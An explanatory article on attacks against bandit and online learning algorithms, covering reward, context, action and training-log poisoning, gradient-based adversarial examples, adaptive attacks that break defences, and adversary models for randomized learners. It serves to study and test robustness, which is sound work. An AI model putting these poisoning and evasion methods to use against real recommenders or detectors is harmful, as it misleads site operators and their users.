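# White-box attacks on online learners and bandits: what knowing the algorithm lets an attacker do

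## How a learning system is attacked round by round

An online learning algorithm is a machine learning algorithm that makes a series of decisions and adjusts itself after each one. Websites use such algorithms to choose news articles, advertisements and search results. The algorithm learns from the data it receives, so an attacker who can alter the data can steer its later decisions. How well this works depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the algorithm and its settings, and can predict how a given change to the data will affect its behaviour. Studies differ in whether the attacker also knows the algorithm's stored data, its random draws or the true quality of each option.

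Much of the research concerns bandit algorithms, which receive feedback only on the option they choose. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), because a gambler facing K machines learns what each one pays only by playing it. Researchers therefore call each option an arm.

The usual example is a news site with K articles and room to feature one. The site picks an article for each visitor based on what it knows about them, such as age or reading history. A click counts as a reward of 1 and no click as 0. The site never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on an article it did not show. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested an algorithm for this problem on a log of more than 33 million events from Yahoo's front page. It earned 12.5 percent more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that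 ignored who the visitor was.

One round at such a site runs as follows.

1. A visitor arrives, and the site assembles the context, a list of numbers that describes the visitor and the available articles.
2. The learner (the bandit algorithm) reads the context.
3. The learner scores the articles from its stored data and chooses one. Some algorithms make a random draw at this point.
4. The web server displays the chosen article.
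5. The visitor clicks or does not click, which fixes the reward.
6. The learner receives the reward.
7. The learner stores the context, the article and the reward, and updates itself.

On a large site these steps run on different machines. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun et al., 2018) points out that this separation gives attackers places to interfere, for instance where the system matches a click to its article, or where it sends the pair to the module that does the updating.

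### Four places to interfere

An attacker can start before the first visitor arrives. Many sites first train the learner on a log of past interactions, and *Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who adds fake records to that log and then never touches the system again. Fake reviews are an everyday counterpart. The paper cites research on Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in exchange for five stars. An attacker can also tamper with data after launch, because sites often carry out step 7 in batches. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) describes an intruder who gets into a news site's back end at night and alters the day's click records before the update, so that the site follows the resulting policy the next day.

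Within a round, an attacker can alter the context between steps 1 and 2. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of malware on a visitor's computer that rewrites the browsing history the site relies on. The visitor still clicks according to their real preferences, but the learner records the click with a false context.

An attacker can swap the action between steps 3 and 4. Liu and Lai (2020), in *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, analyse an attacker who lets the learner choose article A but makes the server show article C, so that the learner records the reaction to C under A. This attacker can choose which article the reward comes from, but not the reward itself. An attacker who changes the reward between steps 5 and 6 has more direct control. In Jun and colleagues' set-up, the attacker sees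 which arm the learner chose and what it earned, then passes on a different number.

| Place | Point in the round | First choice by the learner that it can change | Measure of attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training log | Before launch, or between batch updates | The first one after launch or update | Number of fake records (Zeng and colleagues); squared size of the changes to stored rewards (Ma and colleagues) |
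| Context | Between steps 1 and 2 | The current one | Size of the change to the context, summed over rounds (Garcelon and colleagues) |
| Action | Between steps 3 and 4 | The next one, although the visitor sees the wrong article at once | Number of rounds with a swap (Liu and Lai) |
| Reward | Between steps 5 and 6 | The next one | Absolute change to the reward, summed over rounds (Jun and colleagues) |

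Writers often describe an attack as coming "before" or "after" the learner, which can refer either to when the learner reads its input (step 2) or to when it chooses an action (step 3). A false context comes before both moments, and a false reward in transit comes after both. An important class of models also lets the attacker act between them. In the corruption model, the attacker must fix its changes to the rewards of all K articles before the learner draws its choice, but this requirement allows it to know the context already. In the attack model, the attacker sees the choice first and then alters only the reward that the learner will receive.

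Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, illustrate the difference between the attack and corruption models with an attacker who wants to make the best arm look worse than it is. In the attack model, the attacker alters the reward only in rounds when the learner picks that arm, which become rare once the arm looks bad. In the corruption model, it cannot tell which rounds these will be, so it has to alter the arm's reward in every round.

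An attacker that moves before the learner can sometimes still predict the learner's choice. The context attacker of Garcelon and colleagues acts before the learner has read anything, but it first computes which arm the learner would pick for the true context, and leaves the context unchanged if that arm is already one it wants. The calculation is exact because the learner they attack, LinUCB, does not choose arms randomly.

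### Five rules for choosing an article

Suppose a site has shown article A to 900 visitors and got 90 clicks, a rate of 0.10. It has shown article B to 100 visitors and got 8 clicks, a rate of 0.08. A looks better, but the estimate for B is based on little data, and any learner can improve it only by showing B more.

**ε-greedy** handles this by experimenting in some rounds. With probability $\epsilon_t$, it shows an article picked uniformly at random, and otherwise it shows the one with the highest click rate so far. With $\epsilon_t = 0.1$, it would show A with probability 0.95.

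**UCB** (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each article's click rate for how little the site knows about it. In the version that Jun and colleagues attack, the learner first tries each article once and from then on shows the one with the largest value of

$$\hat\mu_i + 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the click rate of article i, $N_i$ the number of times the site has shown it, and $\sigma$ a bound on the noise in the rewards, which for clicks can be one half. Article A scores about 0.10 + 0.13 = 0.23 and article B about 0.08 + 0.39 = 0.47. UCB shows B, with certainty.

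**LinUCB**, the algorithm that Li and colleagues tested at Yahoo, applies the same idea to visitors who differ. It assumes that the chance of a click on article a is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context x. It estimates the weights $\hat\theta_a$ by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on the visitors who saw that article, and shows the article with the largest value of

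$$x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}.$$

The matrix $A_a$ is the identity matrix plus the sum of $xx^\top$ over all earlier visitors who saw article a. The square root is therefore large for a visitor unlike any of them, and the constant α sets how much weight that uncertainty gets.

**Thompson sampling** uses random draws to account for the uncertainty. For click data, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) gives a rule in which the system draws one number for each article from the distribution Beta(S + 1, F + 1), where S and F count the article's clicks and non-clicks. The system then shows the article with the largest number. An article with little data has a wide distribution, so it occasionally gets a high draw. In the example, A would be shown roughly seven times out of ten.

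**Hedge**, also known as exponential weights, keeps a running total $L_i$ of each option's losses (a loss is one minus the reward) and picks option i with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{-\eta L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\eta L_j}},$$

where η sets how sharply it reacts. If two options' totals differ by 10 and η is 0.1, it picks the better one about 73 percent of the time. Hedge needs to see the losses of all K options in every round, which a news site cannot supply. A bandit version named Exp3 fills the gap with estimates: it divides the loss it observed by the probability of the choice it made, and enters zero for the other options.

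Apart from ties, UCB and LinUCB are deterministic given their history, so anyone with the learner's records and the current context can compute its next choice. For ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and Hedge, the same information is enough to compute only the probability of each choice. No change to past rewards can make a randomized learner pick the target with certainty, so the attacker in Liu and Shroff's *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2019) aims to make the target likely in the next round. Against ε-greedy, the attacker can give the target article the best record but cannot control the rounds in which the learner chooses at random.

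### Regret, cost and success

The standard score for an online learner is its regret, the amount by which it fell short of the best fixed choice. If $r_t(a)$ is the reward that article a would have earned in round t, and $a_t$ is the article the learner chose, the regret over T rounds is

$$R_T = \max_a \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t).$$

When contexts matter, regret compares the learner with the best fixed rule, which may assign different articles to different visitors. Theorems usually bound expected regret. A no-regret learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, written $R_T = o(T)$. For example, a regret of $\sqrt{T}$ means 100 lost clicks in 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in a million, so the average loss per visitor shrinks towards zero.

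Exploration has to decrease over time for this to happen. As the survey *Online Learning* (2018) notes, ε-greedy with a constant ε has regret proportional to T, because it never stops showing bad articles at random. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a schedule, $\epsilon_t = K/(d^2t)$, under which regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. However, d must be smaller than the gap between the best article and the runner-up, and the site does not know that gap in advance.

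When a learner is under attack, regret can be computed on the raw rewards that the environment produced or on the rewards the attacker altered. Wang and colleagues use the raw rewards. By this definition, a site that shows a poor article all day because someone forged clicks on it has high regret, even if its own click data look good.

The attacker wants the learner to choose a particular article, the target arm, and the size of every change it makes counts toward a total. Jun and colleagues call an attack successful if the learner chooses the target in T − o(T) rounds, meaning all but a vanishing share, and their attacks achieve this with a total change that grows only with log T. Garcelon and colleagues include a limit in their definition of success, requiring the total change to grow more slowly than T. They point out that without such a limit, fooling the learner is easy and the attack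 may take more effort than the damage is worth. When the rewards are clicks, no single change can exceed 1, so an attacker who rewrites the reward in every round makes a total change of at most T. A limit proportional to T could therefore let the attacker control all the data, and we would learn nothing about the learner from that attack's success.

The limit also separates good attack plans from bad ones. Suppose the best article has a true click rate of 0.10 and the target has 0.04. The attacker could add fake clicks to the target until it looks best, which takes a little over 0.06 clicks on average each time the site shows it. If the plan works, the site shows the target almost always, so the attacker adds around 60,000 clicks over a million rounds. The attacker could instead remove clicks from the competitors. This requires changes only when the site shows a competitor, which happens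 less and less often as the attack succeeds. Jun and colleagues make this argument in general form, and their attacks lower the competitors' observed click rates for that reason.

This does depend on the attacker tampering round by round. Zeng and colleagues prove that if an attacker instead plants all the fake records before launch, the attack on UCB that needs the fewest records must use a substantial share of them to promote the target when the target's true reward is close to the lowest value allowed. With K articles and T rounds, the number of fake records grows like K log T when the target is well above that minimum, and like $T^{2/3}(K\log T)^{1/3}$ when it is close to it. Both attacks count as successful because both numbers grow more slowly than T, but for ten articles and a million rounds the two expressions come to about 138 and 52,000, before constants.

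Success also depends on the learner. A site with ten articles that runs ε-greedy with a constant ε of 0.1 gives at least nine percent of its rounds to non-target articles, however the attacker changes the rewards, so no reward attack on it can meet the criterion. A learner that stops exploring once its uncertainty is low does better on unmanipulated data, but an attacker can make it choose the target in almost every round.

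### Forged rewards and hostile ones

Online learning theory included adversaries long before anyone studied these attacks. Its "adversarial" setting drops the assumption that each article has a stable click rate and lets an opponent pick the losses instead. In that setting, Exp3 guarantees that its regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ for any sequence of losses, but this guarantee does not make a learner safe from tampering.

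In the adversarial setting, the losses are real. If readers tire of a story the moment the site features it, the site has lost those clicks and should respond to the loss. Jun and colleagues point out that the reward the learner observes in this setting, however hostile its source, is still the one it wants to maximize. When an attacker tampers with the reward, that is no longer true. In *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits*, Ma and Zhou (2023) distinguish an "environmental adversary", who sets the true losses, from an "attacker", who changes them before the learner sees them. The distinction can blur in practice, since one of their examples of an attack is a seller who hands out coupons, and a purchase made because of a coupon is still a real purchase.

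The two opponents' goals may also differ, since the environmental adversary wants high regret, whereas an attacker with a target arm may leave the regret almost unchanged. Ma and Zhou construct a case with two arms in which the better one loses $1 - 1/\sqrt{T}$ per round and the worse one loses 1. For $T = 10{,}000$, these losses are 0.99 and 1, so a learner that picks the worse arm every round ends with a regret of 100, exactly $\sqrt{T}$. An attacker could therefore hold the learner on the worse arm for the whole run without violating a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$.

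When the gap between the arms is larger, the learner's regret guarantee helps the attacker. Suppose the attacker draws up a table of false losses in advance and replaces every loss the learner would have seen with the entry from the table. Because the learner sees only these false losses, its regret bound holds for them. If the target arm clearly has the lowest losses in the table, a no-regret learner must choose it in nearly every round, since choosing other arms more often would give it high regret on those losses.

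## White-box access to a fixed classifier and to a system that keeps learning

An attacker with a table of false losses needs to know only that the learner's regret grows slowly. Other attacks require knowing the learner's scoring formula or the numbers it has stored. Researchers call several of these attacks white-box, a term from work on image classifiers, whose weights stay fixed during an attack.

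### How known weights become an attack

An image classifier computes a score for each label from the pixels and from weights that it acquired in training. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. The term comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For an image x and a wrong label l of the attacker's choosing, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f output that label:

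$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m.$$

They solved this approximately with a standard optimization program that uses the gradient, which shows how much the classifier's loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. Anyone who has the weights can compute the gradient exactly. On handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, changes with an average size of about 0.06 made a classifier wrong every time. Random noise of size 1 left the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51 percent of them right.

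In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues independently found much the same method while studying detectors for malicious PDF files. Their attacker uses gradient descent on a file's features to lower the detector's "malicious" score, stopping at a maximum distance from the original. The gradient can lead into regions with no training data, where the score means little, so they added a term that pulls the file towards known harmless ones. They also distinguished an attacker with "perfect knowledge" of the trained detector from one with "limited knowledge", who knows the features and the type of detector but has to train a substitute on similar data.

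Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the search to a single step. A classifier with four inputs is enough to derive it. Let the weights be w = (2, −1, 3, −2), let the score be $s = w^\top x$, and let the classifier answer y = +1 when the score is positive and y = −1 otherwise. Logistic regression trains such a classifier with the loss

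$$J = \log(1 + e^{-ys}), \qquad \nabla_x J = -y\,\sigma(-ys)\,w,$$

where σ is the logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Take the input x = (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.7), whose correct answer is +1. Its score is 1.0 − 0.6 + 1.2 − 1.4 = 0.2, so the classifier gets it right. Since σ(−0.2) is about 0.45, the gradient is about (−0.90, 0.45, −1.35, 0.90).

Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε = 0.05. For a small change η, the loss rises by about $\eta^\top \nabla_x J$. This sum is largest when every entry of η uses its full allowance and has the same sign as the gradient's entry:

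$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J) = (-0.05,\ 0.05,\ -0.05,\ 0.05).$$

The new input, (0.45, 0.65, 0.35, 0.75), has a score of −0.2, so the classifier now outputs −1. An attacker without the weights could try random signs, but only 2 of the 16 possible patterns make the score negative.

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method. On a linear classifier, no other change within the limit does more damage. It moves the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, here 0.05 × 8 = 0.4. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the shift is εmn, so it grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. If the signs are chosen at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the shift is typically about εm√n if the weights are similar in size. For a digit image of 784 pixels, knowing the signs of the weights therefore makes the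 shift about 28 times larger.

In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment on telling handwritten 3s from 7s, altering the images with ε = 0.25 raised a logistic regression model's error rate from 1.6 percent to 99 percent. The step is only an approximation for a deep network, because the network is not linear, but one they tested on all ten digits still misclassified 89.4 percent of the altered images.

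### Why researchers assume full knowledge

Many researchers responded with defences, and most of these failed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, describes some of these failures. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and they also defeated defensive distillation, a well-known training method. Later groups broke other defences. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) lists one study that broke seven of nine defences from a single conference and another that broke thirteen.

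Defences often made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Suppose the owner of the four-input classifier rounds its score to +1 or −1. The gradient of the rounded output is zero almost everywhere, so a program that follows it has no direction in which to change the input. But the altered input above still changes the answer, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can use the gradient of the unrounded score instead.

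For this reason Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask anyone who proposes a defence to test it against adaptive attacks, which are designed for that defence by someone who knows how it works. They base this on Kerckhoffs's principle. Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote in the nineteenth century that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design. Cryptographers follow him by publishing their algorithms and keeping only the key secret.

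Carlini and colleagues allow a machine learning system to keep a secret of this kind if the owner can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn for each prediction qualify, as long as the defender assumes that the attacker knows their distribution. A single random vector added to every output does not qualify, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

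Secrecy can still be useful even if the principle holds. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) acknowledges that hiding a well-built system's design can make an attacker's work harder, since the attacker must first find out how it works. It objects to secrecy because experience in computer security shows that secrecy tends to weaken designs over time.

White-box access is still a standard assumption. Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the training settings, and say the main reason to study such attackers is to test the worst case. They also classify attacks adapted to a known defence as white-box. However, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that most defences for language models are never tested against strong adaptive attacks, and its own attacks fully or substantially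 broke twelve well-known defences. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a defence that used a randomized model held up better than a comparable one because the randomness made it harder to train an attack against it.

An attacker who knows about a defence can do much better just by changing what it measures. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) studies attackers who try to tell whether particular data went into training. Its score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. One defence reduced a naive attacker's score to 0.548, but an attacker who knew about the defence and switched to another statistic scored 0.694.

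Even when a model is fixed, an attacker can know how the system works without having its weights. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, the adaptive attacker knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but has no access to its weights or gradients.

### Six things an attacker might know

For an online learner there is more to keep apart. An attacker might know any of the following.

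1. *That the learner is no-regret.* This describes its behaviour over the whole run and is true of many different algorithms. It does not tell the attacker what the learner will do in any particular round.
2. *Its selection and update rule*, for instance that the site runs LinUCB. The rule includes small matters such as how the learner breaks ties.
3. *Its settings*, such as LinUCB's α or Hedge's η. In the earlier example of articles A and B, UCB would have shown A instead of B if the learner's owner had set the uncertainty bonus to a twentieth of its size.
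4. *Its internal state*: the click rates, counts, matrices or weights that it has stored at this moment.
5. *Its random draw in the current round*, if it makes one.
6. *The environment's true parameters*, such as each article's real click rate. These are not part of the learner, which runs experiments precisely because it does not know them either.

Biggio and colleagues made a similar list of what an attacker may know about a classifier: the training data, the features, the type of algorithm, the trained model, and feedback on inputs the attacker chooses. For a fixed classifier, the trained model matters most, because an attacker who has its weights doesn't need to know how it was trained. A copy of an online learner's internal state is out of date after the next update unless the attacker can keep it current.

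### Recomputing the learner's state

For a deterministic learner, the attacker can do this with the rule, the settings and a full record of the inputs. Write $s_t$ for the internal state, $x_t$ for the context, $a_t$ for the chosen arm and $r_t$ for the reward. Then

$$a_t = \pi(s_t, x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t, a_t, r_t),$$

where π is the selection rule and U the update rule. The settings fix the starting state $s_1$. From $s_1$ and $x_1$ the attacker computes $a_1$, adding $r_1$ gives $s_2$, and so on up to the present round. The attacker does not even need a record of the learner's choices, because the rule reproduces them.

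LinUCB makes a convenient example, because its whole state consists of two running sums per article. One is the matrix $A_a$ from its scoring formula. The other, $b_a$, adds up the reward times x over the same visitors, as in the pseudo-code given by Liu and Lai, in *Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*. Suppose there are two articles, P and Q, and the context is a single number. Then $A_a$ starts at 1 and $b_a$ at 0, the estimated weight is $b_a/A_a$, and with α = 1 an article's score is

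$$x\,\frac{b_a}{A_a} + \frac{|x|}{\sqrt{A_a}}.$$

Ties go to P. An attacker who has seen the contexts 1, 2, 1 and the outcomes click, no click, click can fill in everything else:

| Visitor | Context | Score of P | Score of Q | Article shown | Outcome | Sums for that article afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | P (tie) | Click | $A_P = 2,\ b_P = 1$ |
| 2 | 2 | 2.41 | 2.00 | P | No click | $A_P = 6,\ b_P = 1$ |
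| 3 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.00 | Q | Click | $A_Q = 2,\ b_Q = 1$ |
| 4 | 1 | 0.57 | 1.21 | Q | | |

The last row is a prediction, which the attacker can make as soon as the fourth visitor's context is known.

The record has to be complete. An attacker who missed the second visitor would compute a score of 1.21 for P at the third visit and expect the site to show P, but it shows Q. The record must also contain the rewards the learner received, which differ from what visitors did if the attacker has been altering rewards. If the site trained the learner on an old log before launch, the record must include that log. For a randomized learner, it must also include the learner's choices.

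### What changes when the victim learns

Some of the classifier attack survives. Within a single round, LinUCB's score is a known function of the context, and an attacker with the current state can differentiate it:

$$\nabla_x\left(x^\top\hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}\right) = \hat\theta_a + \frac{\alpha A_a^{-1}x}{\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}}.$$

The difference between two articles' gradients shows which small change to the context favours one article over the other, just as the weights did for the four-input classifier. But in the table, the site's estimated weight for P falls from 0.5 to 0.17 after one visitor, so a change the attacker worked out before that update may fail after it.

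An online learner trains on the inputs it receives in use, so a manipulated input can affect the current choice and all later ones. By contrast, *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of malware detection, notes that an attacker facing a trained detector can treat each malicious file separately, because changing one does not affect the others. Vassilev and colleagues observe that most research places an attack either in the training stage or after deployment, but for an online learner these stages overlap.

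In the table, this happens by the second visitor. If the attacker erases the first visitor's click, $b_P$ stays at 0, and P's score for the second visitor is 1.41 instead of 2.41. The site then shows Q, which scores 2.00. From then on, the attacker's record of what would have happened is useless, because it contains the second visitor's reaction to P, and nobody observed their reaction to Q. The attacker still knows exactly how the learner would respond to a click or a non-click, but doesn't know whether the visitor will click.

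An attacker who wants to plan several rounds ahead therefore has to predict future contexts and rewards. Knowing the learner's code does not help with this, and knowing the environment's true parameters helps only on average. For example, an attacker who knows that the click rate is 0.10 still cannot tell whether the next visitor will click.

The size of an attack is also measured differently. Work on classifiers usually limits the change to each input, for example to ε = 0.05, and counts an attack as successful if it stays within that limit, without adding up the changes across inputs. For online learners the total change matters, as in the definition of success given earlier. A change of 0.01 in every round looks harmless but adds up to 10,000 after a million rounds. An attacker may do better to make a few large changes early on, when the learner has little data and each record has more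 influence.

### Two meanings of "white-box"

Papers on bandits disagree about which of the six kinds of knowledge "white-box" covers. Garcelon and colleagues use the term for their attack on contexts. Their attacker predicts LinUCB's choice, which requires knowing the rule, the settings and the state. The attacker does not know the articles' true weights, but it needs only a lower bound on the target's expected reward. Garcelon and colleagues suggest that an advertiser could estimate this bound from its own earlier campaigns.

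In *Efficient Action Poisoning Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2021) instead define a white-box attacker as one that knows the true coefficient vector of every arm, and so the average reward of every arm for every context. The attacker uses this knowledge to swap the learner's actions. The attack works on any no-regret algorithm for linear contextual bandits, even if the attacker doesn't know which one the learner uses. Their black-box attacker knows neither the coefficients nor the algorithm.

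| Kind of knowledge | Garcelon and colleagues, attack on contexts | Liu and Lai, attack on actions |
|---|---|---|
| Learner is no-regret | Not needed separately, since the rule is known | Needed |
| Rule and settings | Needed | Not needed |
| Internal state | Needed | Not needed |
| Current random draw | LinUCB makes none | Not needed |
| True parameters | Lower bound on the target's reward | Needed for every arm |

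The two definitions hardly overlap. Liu and Lai's attacker need not be white-box in the sense used here, which means knowing the learner's algorithm and settings. This matters for comparing results. Carlini and colleagues point out that a defence that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one. This holds because the white-box attacker knows everything the black-box attacker knows and more. Neither of the two bandit attackers knows everything the other does, so a learner that withstood one could still fall to the other.

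### When the assumption is realistic

The rule is the easiest thing for an attacker to learn. Companies publish their methods, as the Yahoo team did with LinUCB, and Vassilev and colleagues note that machine learning systems often use open-source libraries. A publication may leave out the settings, or the site may have changed them since, but an insider could supply them.

Obtaining the internal state requires more access. An intruder in a site's back end could read it directly, and an attacker who intercepts data packets, the kind of access Liu and Lai describe, could recompute it. An ordinary visitor sees only their own row of the history, which on a busy site is far too little to recompute the state.

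The two conditions that Carlini and colleagues set for a secret suggest that a site may count on hiding its random draws but not its internal state. The site cannot replace its internal state after a leak without losing what it has learned, and it reveals some of that state every time it shows an article. The random draw is safer because the site makes a new one each round. The site cannot hide the true click rates because it does not have them. Liu and Lai call exact knowledge of the coefficients "often unrealistic" and study that case mainly as a step towards their black-box attack.

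Critics of the white-box assumption can point to real attacks that seem not to have needed gradients. Vassilev and colleagues describe 4,600 images that a commercial phishing-page detector could not classify confidently. Researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimization methods from the literature. In another of their cases, a man in New Jersey used wigs to get past a face recognition service.

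The usual reply is that a test should look for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have slightly less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion, whereas an attacker who knows the system can go straight to it. This is a good reason to test defences against an attacker who knows everything, and a learner that passes has a stronger claim to robustness than one that passes a weaker test.

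Most of the bandit papers discussed so far, by contrast, show that some attack succeeds, and the more knowledge an attack requires, the less evidence it provides about a site's actual risk. Garcelon and colleagues' attack on rewards works against any no-regret learner with bounded rewards, so it applies more widely than their attack on contexts, which they prove for LinUCB. But the attack on rewards requires access to the rewards, so an attacker who can alter only contexts may have no use for it.

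## What the attacker can predict about a randomized learner

An attacker who has a deterministic learner's code and a complete record of its inputs can compute its next choice. A randomized learner's choice also depends on a random draw, which is in neither the code nor the record. This protection is easiest to measure in a simpler setting than the news site, called prediction with expert advice. In each round, the learner follows one of its options, called "experts", and then finds out the losses of all of them.

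### Two experts, 100 rounds

Suppose there are two experts, A and B, and an attacker sets their losses for 100 rounds. If the learner is deterministic, the attacker can compute which expert the learner will follow in each round, then give that expert a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. The learner loses 100. The two experts' losses add up to 100, so the better expert loses at most 50 and the learner's regret is at least 50. With N experts, the same attack causes any deterministic learner a regret of at least T(1 − 1/N) over T rounds.

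The learner's choices depend only on its code and on the losses, and the attacker sets the losses. The attacker can therefore run a copy of the learner and write down all 100 rounds before the real game starts.

Suppose instead that the learner uses Hedge with $\eta = \sqrt{8\ln N/T}$, about 0.24 here, and that the attacker knows everything except the current draw. The attacker can still compute the probabilities and give the loss to the expert that Hedge is more likely to follow. In the first round the probabilities are equal, and the attacker gives the loss to A. Hedge then follows B with probability 0.5586, so the attacker gives the next loss to B. The experts are now level again, and the pattern repeats every two rounds. Over 100 rounds, Hedge's expected loss is about 50 × 0.5 + 50 × 0.5586, or 52.9, while each expert loses 50, so the expected regret is only 2.9.

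Other losses may do more damage, but none can push the expected regret above $\sqrt{(T/2)\ln N}$, which is about 5.9. The proof is short, and it shows exactly where the hidden draw matters. Let $\ell_t(i)$ be expert i's loss in round t, and let $W_t$ be the sum of Hedge's weights $e^{-\eta L_i}$ before that round. Each weight shrinks by a factor of $e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)}$, so

$$\frac{W_{t+1}}{W_t} = \sum_i p_t(i)\,e^{-\eta \ell_t(i)} \le \exp\!\left(-\eta\, p_t\cdot\ell_t + \frac{\eta^2}{8}\right).$$

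The inequality is Hoeffding's lemma, which holds for any losses between 0 and 1. The weights start at a total of N, and at the end the total is at least the best expert's own weight, $e^{-\eta L^*}$. Multiplying over all rounds and taking logarithms gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^T p_t\cdot\ell_t - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8},$$

and the chosen η makes the right-hand side as small as possible. Many papers use looser constants: the version that Peng and Zhang (2022) state in *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* gives about 16.7 for the same game.

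This derivation holds however the attacker chooses the losses, even if it looks at the code, the weights and every past draw. But the left-hand side contains $p_t\cdot\ell_t$, the average of the experts' losses weighted by their probabilities, while the learner incurs the loss of the one expert it draws. The two are equal in expectation only if the attacker sets the losses without knowing that draw.

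An attacker who sees each draw assigns the loss to the expert drawn. The learner then loses 100 and has regret of at least 50, as if it had not randomized. The inequality still limits the weighted loss to 55.9, but it does not limit the learner's actual loss.

### Oblivious, adaptive and anticipatory adversaries

An oblivious adversary fixes all the losses before the first round. It may know the learner's code, which is enough to predict every choice a deterministic learner will make. An adaptive adversary sets each round's losses after seeing the learner's earlier choices. Peng and Zhang define a strong adaptive adversary, which also sees the learner's current probabilities.

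*Adversaries in Online Learning Revisited* (Pokutta and Xu, 2021) distinguishes adversaries by whether they can react to $\xi_t$, the learner's random draw in round t, when they move in that round. A non-anticipatory adversary can react to draws from earlier rounds, but not to $\xi_t$ or later draws. An anticipatory adversary can also react to $\xi_t$, but not to later draws. If the learner is deterministic, there is no draw to anticipate, so an adversary who sees the learner's choice before setting the losses still counts as non-anticipatory.

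| Adversary | What the losses in round t may depend on | Expected regret of tuned Hedge with two experts and 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | The learner's code and settings | At most 5.9 |
| Adaptive | Also its choices up to round t − 1 | At most 5.9 |
| Strong adaptive | Also its internal state, and so its probabilities in round t | At most 5.9 |
| Anticipatory | Also its draw in round t | At least 50 under the attack above |

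Hedge's probabilities depend only on past losses, which the attacker set, so the attacker can compute them without watching the learner. Observing Hedge's choices gives the attacker no new information unless it can see the current draw. Exp3 learns only the loss of the option it chose, so its probabilities also depend on its earlier draws, and an attacker who cannot see those draws cannot compute its probabilities.

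In bandit problems, the attacker knows the learner's choice before tampering under the attack model but not under the corruption model, and this difference changes how much regret a given amount of tampering can cause. An attacker who falsifies contexts must act before the learner makes its random draw, so against Thompson sampling it can change the probability of each choice but cannot be sure which one the learner will make.

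Terminology varies. The older terms "adaptive-online" and "adaptive-offline" come from work by Shai Ben-David and colleagues in the early 1990s, and Allan Borodin and Ran El-Yaniv's 1998 textbook on online computation also uses them. In that work, an adversary sends an algorithm a series of requests, such as pages to load into a computer's fast memory, and must serve the same requests itself so that their performance can be compared. Both kinds of adversary choose each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers. The adaptive-online adversary must serve each request as it makes it, while the adaptive-offline adversary waits until the end and then serves the whole sequence optimally. The two terms therefore distinguish the benchmarks used to judge the algorithm, not how much the adversary sees.

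Some later accounts nevertheless describe the adaptive-offline adversary as one that knows the output of the random number generator, which is closer to Pokutta and Xu's anticipatory adversary. This can mislead, because Ben-David and colleagues proved that randomization does not help against an adaptive-offline adversary. Their theorem is about the ratio between the two costs and does not apply to regret against an adaptive adversary, where randomizing lowers the regret bound in the two-expert game from 50 to 5.9.

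### Weak and strong learners

Pokutta and Xu call a learner strong if its regret bound holds against anticipatory adversaries, and weak if the bound holds only against non-anticipatory ones.

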